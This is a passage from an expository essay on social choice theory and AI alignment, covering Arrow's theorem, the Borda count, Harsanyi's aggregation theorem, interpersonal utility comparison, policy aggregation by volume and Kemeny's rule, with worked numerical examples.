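where the star stands for some way of combining two degrees, called a triangular norm. It might be the smaller of the two numbers, their product, or their sum minus 1 (or 0 if that is negative). With degrees of 0.6 and 0.7, these give 0.6, 0.42 and 0.3, so the demand on r(x, z) gets weaker.

*Arrow's theorem and max-star transitivity* (Duddy, Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2011) shows that a non-dictatorial rule can meet counterparts of unanimity and independence exactly when the version of transitivity used has a zero divisor, meaning that two positive degrees can combine to give 0. The sum minus 1, with negative results set to 0, has this property, since 0.4 and 0.5 combine to give 0. The smaller number and the product do not.

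The mean shows why the permissive version helps. If every agent's degrees satisfy the inequality for the sum minus 1, the averages do too, because we can add up the inequalities and divide by the number of agents. The stricter versions can fail with just two agents. If one ranks z above x above y and the other ranks y above z above x, the averages are 0.5 for x over y, 0.5 for y over z, and 0 for x over z. The version using the smaller number requires at least 0.5 for x over z, and the version using the product requires at least 0.25.

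The drawback of this definition is that it counts the majority cycle as transitive, so the rule can satisfy the axioms and still leave the group without a best option. If the three agents report only their rankings, the average degrees are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C, and 1/3 for A over C. These degrees count as transitive because 2/3 + 2/3 - 1 = 1/3.

### Restricting the profiles

Requiring a result at every profile makes sense only if every profile could occur. Suppose the options are income taxes of 0, 20 and 40 per cent, and each agent has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it on either side. Such preferences are single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of agents, majority comparison always gives an ordering. The median agent's favourite comes first, because the median agent and everyone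 with a higher favourite prefer it to any lower rate, while the median agent and everyone with a lower favourite prefer it to any higher rate.

If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. In the three-agent profile, agent 1 ranks C last, agent 2 ranks A last and agent 3 ranks B last, so no arrangement of the options on a line makes the profile single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) also points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

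With an even number of agents, majority comparisons can be intransitive even when preferences are single-peaked on a line. If one agent ranks C above A above B and another ranks B above C above A, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both agents prefer C to A. Adding a "phantom" agent with fixed single-peaked preferences solves this, but someone has to choose those preferences.

*Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends Arrow's theorem to rules that work from a sample of people and issues, and shows that the impossibility holds if and only if the permitted preferences have a cyclic structure. This supports the idea that a restriction works by excluding cycles. But a group can exclude cycles only if it has good reason to think they won't occur. It may be possible to place everyone on a line when the only issue is a tax rate, but this is usually not possible for norms that affect equality,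 fairness and personal income at once. List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion sometimes makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, but a rule that relies on this gives no answer when discussion doesn't have that effect.

### Weakening independence

The usual reply to Arrow is to weaken the independence condition. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, first shows why the condition is useful. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 per cent moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Independence rules out spoilers like Rubio because it doesn't let the result between Trump and Kasich change unless some voter's ranking of the two changes.

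Maskin argues that the condition also discards useful information. Suppose 45 per cent of voters rank x above z above y, and the other 55 per cent rank y above x above z. The Borda count gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, so x gets 245 points per 100 voters and y gets 210. If the first group moves z to the bottom, x still has 245 but y rises to 255. Y now beats x although no voter has changed how they rank the two, so the Borda count violates independence. But the change may be reasonable, because z's place between x and y was evidence that the first group saw a large gap between them.

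This inference rests on Maskin's assumption of an observer who, before learning the rankings, has no reason to expect the options' utilities to differ. For that observer, the expected gap between two options is larger if a third lies between them. Modified independence therefore requires the collective comparison of x and y to be the same under two sets of rankings only when each agent orders x and y the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. This still rules out spoilers like Rubio, whom no voter ranked between the other two.

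Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain, equal treatment of agents and options, positive response to changes in an option's favour, continuity, and a mild consistency condition for combining groups of voters. The theorem assumes infinitely many voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits sensitivity to small changes.

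Which rules remain possible also depends on the number of options. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) found rules other than the Borda count that meet modified independence with three options. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) proved that with four or more options, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and unanimity and treats all voters and all options equally, even when the number of voters is finite.

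This is a strong case for Borda if a group has only rankings, but Borda does not recover the missing utilities. In the three-agent profile, the average gap is 0.5 between neighbouring options and 1 between an agent's best and worst, the same two-to-one ratio that Borda scores assume. The Borda count still produces a three-way tie because it assigns the average gap to every agent, including agent 1, who sees little difference between A and B. Maskin also notes that the count implies a comparison between people, even though none of the axioms mentions one. A voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who rank y one place above x.

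Near-copies of an option can also decide the result. If the three agents also consider B′, which each ranks just below B, the Borda scores become 6 for B, 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for B′. Adding a similar copy of C instead would make C win. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them on people's comparisons of responses. Halpern explains that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, the standard method for learning a score from these comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. Models often generate many versions of one answer, so the number of versions can affect which answer the training favours.

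Other ways of weakening independence produce different methods. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines Coherent IIA with five other axioms to derive a method that discards the weakest majorities in each cycle. In the three-agent profile all the majorities are equally large, so this method discards all of them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three methods elect different options. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest majorities, elects B.

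### Leaving options unranked

A group might also accept a less complete ordering. The simplest rule that produces one puts x above y only if everyone prefers x to y, and otherwise leaves them unranked. It is transitive and independent, and has no dictator. In the three-agent profile, though, it ranks nothing, because the agents don't agree on any pair.

A more modest relaxation requires strict preference to be transitive but not indifference, so x can tie with y and y with z even though x ranks above z. Allan Gibbard proved that, under Arrow's other conditions, this permits only oligarchies. The collective ranking follows the members of the oligarchy when they all agree, and never reverses a strict preference held by any one of them. The oligarchy may be a single person, who is then a dictator, or it may include everyone, in which case any single person can block a strict collective preference.

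A group also cannot leave just one comparison in a cycle undecided. If it accepts that A is above B and B is above C, transitivity puts A above C. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must stay uncertain. The three agents can therefore keep at most one of their three equally strong majorities, and the rankings don't indicate which. Eckersley considers several things an AI system could do when its options are unranked, including doing nothing, asking a person, and choosing at random, and finds none of them ideal.

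### Choosing at random

A random rule can treat everyone alike without producing a tie. One such rule draws an agent by lot and adopts that agent's ranking. It respects unanimity, has no dictator before the draw, and ranks x above y with a probability that depends only on how many agents prefer x to y.

For the three agents, this gives each option a one-in-three chance of coming first. A maximal lottery, which is a random choice that no other random choice beats in expected majority margin, gives the same chances here. The expected sum of utilities is 1.57, compared with 1.9 for always choosing B. If the utilities are comparable, fairness between rankings therefore lowers expected welfare by 0.33 on this profile.

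Randomness also doesn't remove the conflict between the majorities. Eckersley shows that for a cycle with n comparisons, any probability distribution over orderings violates at least one comparison with probability 1/n or more. The random draw reaches this limit, since it violates each of the three majorities with probability 1/3.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that random rules may suit language models, whose responses already involve some randomness. On a controversial question, varying the answer could be fairer than always giving the same one, because any single answer may leave out relevant considerations. The case is weaker for a tax law, which would be drawn once and then apply to everyone.

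### Does the theorem make AI alignment impossible?

Some papers draw much broader conclusions from impossibility theorems. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use.

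The recommendation is sensible, but Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule meets a particular list of conditions. It doesn't establish whether one rule or many meet a weaker list. In Maskin's theorem, only one does. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson for rankings that a group must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and that many rules then become available.

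Mishra's example is a majority cycle. Of those giving feedback, 30 per cent rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 has the most first places, response 1 wins if voters eliminate response 3 first, and no response beats both others in pairwise majority votes. Mishra mistakenly calls response 1 the plurality winner and response 2 the majority winner. The example does show that reasonable rules disagree, but a developer could still defend one of them.

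The claim that universal alignment is impossible comes from a different theorem, the liberal paradox that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can give at least two people sole say over a private matter each and also respect unanimity for every preference profile. In Sen's example, a prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, but would rather read it than let a libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, the libertine reads the book, even though both would prefer the prude to read it.

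Mishra adapts this to two people who judge three statements about a political party, but the rankings given produce no conflict. One person ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second person decide between statements 1 and 3, where the two agree anyway, and between 2 and 3, where they disagree. This selects statement 2, and there is no statement that both people prefer to it. Sen's theorem does not depend on this example, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, because Sen proved only that some profiles produce a conflict. The conflict also requires people to care about each other's private choices. A developer could let users settle such matters in their own conversations, though this would sometimes override a unanimous preference about what others do.

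Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints "may not apply to AI systems". One constraint he mentions, that people's preferences are not comparable, is central to Arrow's approach. But the other, that people need an incentive to report truthfully, belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about strategic voting.

Eckersley's own argument rests on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain different people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles for such comparisons can't all hold. One principle is that some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large. By another principle, slightly improving those very good lives and adding a huge number of people whose lives are just worth living makes things no worse. If enough people are added, it is also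 no worse to then give everyone equal welfare, slightly above the level of the added people. Raising everyone's welfare a little more makes things better. Everyone's life is still barely worth living, yet this population is better than the one with very good lives, which contradicts the first principle.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, this conflict remains even if everyone's welfare is known and comparable. It matters for systems whose decisions affect who will exist, but doesn't directly apply to a town choosing norms for a fixed set of residents. Eckersley conjectures that there are similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or depend on too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely. For the three agents, the key assumption is that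 a rule may use only their rankings. If their utilities are comparable and the group wants the highest total, it can choose B.

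## Do degrees of preference make a best rule possible?

Degrees of preference make reasonable rules possible only if one agent's numbers can be compared with another's. Even then, they do not determine one best rule, because different kinds of comparison support different rules and the fullest kinds support many.

In the three-agent profile used to illustrate Arrow's theorem, B has the highest total utility. If we halve agent 2's utilities, so that A gets 0, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.1, the totals become 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.1 for C, and A wins instead. Agent 2 still ranks the options in the same order, and the gap between A and B is still five times the gap between A and C. The group's choice therefore depends on which of agent 2's two sets of numbers is on the same scale as the other agents' utilities.

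### Why strength alone is not enough

If the group does not compare utilities between agents, its ranking must stay the same when we multiply one agent's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, and leave everyone else's unchanged. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof of Sen's result that Arrow's impossibility still holds under this condition.

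Independence, restated for utilities, requires the group's comparison of x and y to depend only on the agents' utilities for x and y. If an agent's two utilities are 0.9 and 1, multiplying by 10 and subtracting 9 turns them into 0 and 1. Rescaling in this way can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so a rule that ignores rescaling can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. It can use only the order of each agent's two utilities, so Arrow's theorem covers it.

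A third option would show whether the gap between x and y is large or small by the agent's own standards, but independence prevents the rule from using one. To solve this problem, the group must either compare utilities between agents or weaken independence and let other options count.

### What each kind of comparison allows

An equal option gives everyone a utility of 2, and an unequal option gives half the group 3 and the other half 1. Taking one agent from each half, the sum of utilities is 4 under both options. The product is 4 under the equal option and 3 under the unequal one, and the minimum is 2 under the equal option and 1 under the unequal one. Maximising the product or the minimum therefore means choosing the equal option. If the better-off half got more than 3, the unequal option would have the higher sum. It would have the higher product only if they got more than 4, and its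 minimum would still be lower however much they got.

These rules also need different information. The table shows what each favours after various changes to the numbers.

| Change to the utilities | Equal option | Unequal option | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | tie | equal | equal |
| Multiply the second agent's by 10 | (2, 20) | (3, 10) | equal | equal | unequal |
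| Add 10 to the second agent's | (2, 12) | (3, 11) | tie | unequal | unequal |
| Square everyone's | (4, 4) | (9, 1) | unequal | equal | equal |

Maximising the sum of utilities requires a common unit, but each agent can have a different zero. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that maximising the product requires a meaningful zero for each agent, but not a common unit. Maximising the minimum requires only a comparison of who is worse off than whom.

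Economists turned this observation into theorems by specifying which changes a rule must ignore and adding a few axioms. All the rules in the next table satisfy independence, treat agents alike, and rank x above y if x is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Separability means agents with the same utility under both options don't affect how the rule ranks them. Continuity means tiny changes in utility don't reverse a clear collective preference. The theorems that use separability require at least three agents.

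| What is comparable between agents | Additional axioms | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none |
| Differences in utility | none | sum |
| Levels of utility | separability, and a ban on always favouring the better-off | leximin |
| Levels and differences | separability, continuity | sum |
| Levels, differences and ratios, with a common zero | separability, continuity | sums of powers |
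| Proportional changes, with all utilities positive | continuity | product |

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved the result for differences. The equal and unequal options show why it holds. If only differences matter, we can subtract 2 from the first agent's utilities and 1 from the second's, which turns the options into (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in which agent gets which utility, so a rule that treats agents alike must rank them equally. The same method works for any two options with equal totals, though larger groups may require several rounds of reordering and subtracting. An option with a higher total must then win, because we could lower everyone's utility a little and it would still be as good as the other option.

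This argument derives utilitarianism in a few steps, but the subtraction removes any information about who was worse off to begin with. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the condition on comparisons builds in the sum's insensitivity to how utility is distributed.

If only utility levels can be compared between agents, squaring everyone's utilities must not change the ranking, which rules out ranking options by the sum. A rule can still rank options by the utility of the agent in a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median. Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off agent has the highest utility, but it treats utilities of (2, 2) and (2, 5) as equally good. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off agents, and so on.

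The proof for leximin concerns conflicts between two agents in which the same agent is worse off under both options. If the rule can use only levels, the axioms imply that it must favour the worse-off agent in all such conflicts or the better-off agent in all of them. Excluding the second possibility leaves leximin. This rule is extreme, since a tiny gain for the worst-off agent outweighs any losses to any number of others who remain better off. A tiny change can also reverse its ranking. For example, it ranks (2, 100) above (2, 3) but (1.999, 100) below (2, 3).

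When levels and differences of utility are both comparable, the other axioms allow only leximin and rules that favour the larger sum of utilities whenever two sums differ. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), showed that if continuity is also required, only ranking by the sum remains. He also gave a reason to doubt the setup. There may be a level of utility below which life becomes miserable, and a rule can't take that level into account if adding the same constant to everyone's utility never changes its ranking.

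Giving zero a fixed meaning solves that problem but allows many more rules. The group can raise each positive utility to a power r and add the results. For each negative utility, it raises the absolute value to the same power, multiplies by β and subtracts the result. With r = 1/2, the equal option scores 2.83 and the unequal one 2.73, but with r = 2, they score 8 and 10. If β is greater than 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Better information doesn't determine r or β, so the group has to decide how much inequality and loss matter.

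Degrees of preference seem to suit this case because 0 always means indifference. The product, often called the Nash product after the mathematician John Nash, doesn't need a common unit. But even with a fixed zero, it can be higher for a change that two agents dislike than for one they both like, because degrees can be negative. For example, the product is 0.25 if both degrees are -0.5, but only 0.16 if both are 0.4.

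A cleverer formula can't fix this. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, by Tsui and Weymark (1997), shows that if each agent's utility has its own unit and all utilities are positive, the only continuous rules that remain are weighted products. Treating agents alike makes the weights equal. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorships remain, even if the rule only has to favour changes that benefit everyone. Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. The theorem assumes that utilities can be any size, but it also applies to degrees between -1 and 1, because dividing everyone's numbers by a large enough constant brings any comparison within those limits.

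### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a sum by a different route, from preferences about risk. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to options. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem has three premises:

- Each agent's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
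- The group's ranking does too.
- If every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some agent also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

Expected utility theory gives a meaning to the size of each agent's utilities. If agent 1 has utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, then getting B for certain is as good for agent 1 as a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C. Economists call these von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The agent's choices fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not the zero or the unit.

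Under the theorem's premises, the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, with positive weights. By the third premise, the group is indifferent whenever every agent is, so its evaluation can depend only on their expected utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each agent the average of the two expected utilities, and the group's value for the coin toss must likewise be the average of its values for the two lotteries. A weighted sum meets this requirement, but a product does not. If two lotteries give two agents expected utilities of (3, 1) and (1, 3), the product is 3 for each lottery, but a coin toss between them gives each agent an expected utility of 2, and the product is 4.

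The same example shows why somemight reject the second premise. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss can be fairer than simply giving one person the advantage, even if the group is indifferent about who gets it. In that case, expected utility theory doesn't allow the group to prefer the toss. One objection to the third premise is that agents may agree on a gamble only because some of them hold false beliefs about the odds. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the group nearly respects unanimity, its ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

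The larger gap is that Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. In the three-agent profile, they allow equal weights, which select B, but also a weight below 0.7 for agent 2, which selects A, or a tripled weight for agent 3, which selects C. Requiring equal weights would not resolve this, because halving agent 2's utilities under equal weights has the same effect as halving agent 2's weight on the original utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem could guarantee equal weights only if the scale of each agent's utilities had a meaning of its own.

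Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society. But the observer must still compare being agent 1 under A with being agent 2 under B, so the argument needs the same common scale. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached maximin, because he rejected expected utility as the way to choose behind the veil of ignorance.

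Applied to alignment, the theorem implies that if the agents and the group evaluate norms by expected alignment, and the group respects unanimity, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' alignments. Every weight must be positive, which rules out complete dictatorship but still allows one agent to have 99.9 per cent of the weight.

### Does the sum measure well-being?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, also objected that adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, even with suitable weights, is utilitarian only if these utilities measure well-being. The utilities are derived from preferences between lotteries, which may also reflect caution.

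Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. The equal option gives two people a well-being of 2 each, and the unequal option gives them 3 and 1, so total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is 2.83 for the equal option and 2.73 for the unequal one. In terms of well-being, the sum therefore gives extra weight to the worse off, which utilitarians reject.

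Harsanyi replied that if we use a set of numbers to represent people's interests in policy, we gain nothing by refusing to call them welfare. Greaves defends him more carefully, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On her view the dispute is about words, because Harsanyi had no independent scale to get wrong and could legitimately use preferences between lotteries to make utilitarianism precise.

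Sen thought introspection could provide a separate scale of well-being, and an agent who reports degrees of preference directly may be relying on such a scale. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considered replies based on measurement theory. He accepted that one reply identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept that it settled the normative issue.

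Greaves's defence seems strong for each person's own scale, but it doesn't help a group choose its rule. She accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and the weights determine the choice between A, B and C, whatever we call the numbers.

### What limits of -1 and 1 do not settle

The limits on degrees of preference don't put agents on a common scale, because the model of Sierra and colleagues has no rule for how strong a preference must be to count as 1, and agents need never use the ends of the scale. Halving all of one agent's degrees keeps them within the limits but can change the group's choice, as halving agent 2's utilities did.

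Limits on reported degrees prevent an agent from overwhelming everyone else by reporting 1,000. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as one reason for putting utilities on a fixed scale. Another, which it calls partly "self-serving", is that researchers have little hope of proving useful welfare guarantees if utilities can be arbitrarily large. Both reasons are practical, and neither is evidence that a degree of 1 represents the same strength of preference in everyone.

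Treating the numbers as comparable is therefore an ethical choice. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) place this choice in a preparatory stage, before any of the theorems apply. They say that thoroughly rational observers can disagree about it and that the theory can hardly settle their disagreement.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes three claims that could justify a common scale. The first is that people's strongest preferences are equally strong. The second is that they differ, but fairness requires treating them as equal so that people with extreme preferences don't dominate. The third is that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but people need some scale to reach an agreement. The first claim could be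 false. The other two could justify giving someone who will lose their home the same influence as someone who mildly dislikes a building's colour, which many people would also find unfair.

Money is another common scale. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers utilities that represent what people would pay for an outcome. If these amounts are meaningful, its axioms include full independence and lead to the sum of the amounts, which economists call surplus. But a rich person may pay more than a poor person for an outcome that matters less to the rich person, so using this scale is again an ethical choice.

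### Equal ranges and equal variances

A group can also build the scale from the agents' preferences. Relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens characterised with axioms in 1999, gives each agent's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds the utilities. In the three-agent profile, each agent's original utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the rule leaves them unchanged and B wins. If agent 2 halves its utilities, the rule scales them back up and B still wins.

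The rule therefore doesn't need comparable utilities as an input. It gives up full independence and lets the whole set of options determine how much each agent's preferences count. When utility scales carry no information, *Rational Bargaining* weakens independence and gets a relative utilitarian solution. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also relaxes independence to get relative utilitarianism. It adds that Dhillon and Mertens's theorem leaves a gap when some agents have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

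The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had already seen this in 1951. Suppose someone proposes option D, with utilities of 0 for agents 1 and 3 and -1 for agent 2. Everyone prefers A to D. But agent 2's utilities now range from -1 to 1, so the rule compresses them, and A, B and C get 0.5, 1 and 0.6 from agent 2. The totals become 2.1 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.6 for C, so proposing D changes the winner from B to A.

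Equal ranges can also give people very unequal influence. Suppose there are 100 options. Xavier gives half of them 0 and the other half 1. Yara gives one option 0, another 1 and the remaining 98 options 0.5. In most comparisons Yara is indifferent or nearly so, while Xavier's scores often differ by 1. If Yara has slight preferences among the 98, Xavier's will almost always override them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean. In this example, that makes Yara's numbers count about seven times as much relative to Xavier's. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same. They tentatively prefer variance because it follows from natural assumptions under two definitions of "equal say", whereas equal range follows under only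 one.

Sen had argued that equal ranges were arbitrary, since one could equally well set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer this particular suggestion with a symmetry test, which requires that two views have the same influence if one exactly reverses the other. Sen's alternative fails because it gives a view with a few very good options more influence than a view with a few very bad ones. Equal range and equal variance both pass.

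Equal range, equal variance and Sen's alternative all select B from the original three options. But when D is added, equal variance also switches from B to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method of this kind can rank A above B, B above C and C above A in three separate choices if its scale depends only on the options currently available. They recommend basing the scale on all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each was to arise. This keeps the scale fixed but makes it very hard to calculate.

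*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same line of research, gives less hope of finding a clearly best method. It states that any scaling method that respects unanimity and satisfies independence is dictatorial, which is Sen's result in another form. Avoiding dictatorship without comparing the strength of different people's preferences still requires letting other options affect how two options are ranked.

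### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, applies this idea to AI systems. The aim is to use each agent's ranking of all the policies a system could follow, but there are far too many policies to list. Each ranking comes from the agent's rewards, which are numerical scores for actions in each state.

The solution is to describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. All the possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in a space of many dimensions. A policy's rank for an agent is the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the agent likes no better than that one. Doubling the agent's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change this fraction.

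Voting rules then apply to policies. A policy's Borda score, for example, is the sum of its fractions over all agents. The paper also defines a policy as q-quantile fair if every agent finds it at least as good as a fraction q of all policies. It proves that some policy always reaches q = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many agents there are and however much they disagree.

The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass. An agent's reward is linear in the frequencies, so the policies it values the same as the central one lie on a flat cut through the centre. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Every agent therefore finds the central policy at least as good as 1/e of the alternatives, measured by volume.

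No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there are three actions and three agents, each of whom dislikes a different action. Any policy must use some action at least a third of the time, and the agent who dislikes it will find the policy at least as good as no more than 4/9 of all policies. With more actions and agents, the limit falls towards 1/e. (The example in the paper has each agent favour a different action, which gives 5/9 with three actions, but reversing the preferences establishes the bound.)

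The central policy does not depend on what the agents want, so the paper looks for the policy with the highest possible q. For each value of q, a standard optimisation method can check whether a suitable policy exists. The resulting policy also gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score. Another guarantee, the proportional veto core, lets any group with a given share of the agents block the same share of policies. The paper shows that a policy satisfying an approximate version of this guarantee always exists, and that an efficient algorithm can find one, given a way to estimate volumes.

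Some familiar rules are much harder to compute. Plurality selects a policy that is optimal for as many agents as possible. No efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation of it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Approval voting is easy if agents approve any policy that beats 1/e of the volume, because some policy then has everyone's approval. If they approve only policies that beat more than 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard. How hard it is to compute the Borda winner is an open question.

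The authors tested several rules in a simulation of an inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five agents each care about a different warehouse, and some penalise incidents up to 20 times as heavily as others. The table compares the results, with each agent's reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means more equal results, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rewards.

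| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Leximin on rewards | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest q | 0.02 | 0.54 |

This shows how badly the sum and leximin can perform if differences in scale are meaningless. If some agents really cared 20 times as much, rescaling their rewards before judging the results would hide how much they gained from the sum. The experiment also leaves out the natural competitor, relative utilitarianism, which rescales rewards before adding them.

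Using volumes still involves comparing agents. Choosing the highest q treats two agents as equally well served if a policy beats the same fraction of alternatives for each, even if one is nearly indifferent among them all. Several policies can also reach the highest q. The suggested tie-break is to choose the one with the greatest sum of rewards, which again requires a common scale for the agents' rewards.

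The way engineers describe the available actions also affects the result. Suppose a system has one state and two actions, and two agents disagree about which action is better. The rule that maximises q gives each action a probability of 50 per cent. If engineers list the first action twice, under two names, the space of policies changes from a line to a triangle, and the rule gives the first action a total probability of about 71 per cent. The agent who prefers that action has gained influence, although nobody's preferences have changed and the system can't do anything new.

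## Is the best collective preference the one closest to everyone's?

Closeness is a good standard when people's preferences are imperfect estimates of a single truth, but it is much harder to defend when people want different things. A group that adopts this standard picks the collective preference that differs least from those of its members. Exaggerating everyone's approval can no longer improve a rule's score, as it could when the score was alignment. But the group must still decide how to measure differences and how to combine them, and these decisions can reverse the result.

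### Kemeny's rule

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the American mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they order differently, or the swap distance. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the agents' rankings:

$$\text{Kemeny}=\arg\min_{\triangleright}\ \sum_{i}\text{swap}(\succ_i,\triangleright).$$

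Suppose nine residents rank the town's three possible projects. Four rank the park above the library above the pool, three rank the library above the pool above the park, and two rank the pool above the park above the library. Majorities prefer the park to the library (6 to 3), the library to the pool (7 to 2) and the pool to the park (5 to 4), so the majority preferences form a cycle. The table shows how many residents disagree with each possible ranking on each pair.

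| Collective ranking | Park and library | Library and pool | Pool and park | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, library, pool | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Library, pool, park | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Library, park, pool | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Pool, park, library | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Park, pool, library | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Pool, library, park | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The first ranking wins. It overrides only the narrowest majority, the five residents who prefer the pool to the park. If only Ana, Ben and Chloe vote, their three rankings tie, with four disagreements each. When there is no cycle, the majority comparisons already form a ranking, and Kemeny's rule returns it.

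Checking every ranking is easy with three options, but 20 options have more than 2 × 10^18 rankings. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the decisions about different pairs of options must fit together in one ranking. This difficulty comes from the number of options rather than voters, so a large city could easily use the rule to rank five values, which have only 120 possible orders.

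### When votes are readings of one truth

In 1988 Peyton Young gave Kemeny's rule a statistical justification. Suppose there is one correct ranking, and each voter reports a noisy reading of it. In the Mallows model of such noise, every additional pair that a voter gets wrong multiplies the probability of that voter's ranking by the same factor φ, which is between 0 and 1. If voters err independently, the probability of the whole profile is proportional to

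$$\varphi^{\,\text{total disagreements with the true ranking}}.$$

Fewer disagreements mean a higher probability, so the Kemeny ranking makes the observed votes most likely. If all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the ranking most likely to be correct. With φ = 1/2, the winning ranking in the table is four times as likely as the runner-up because it has two fewer disagreements. The winning ranking has about a 68 per cent probability of being correct.

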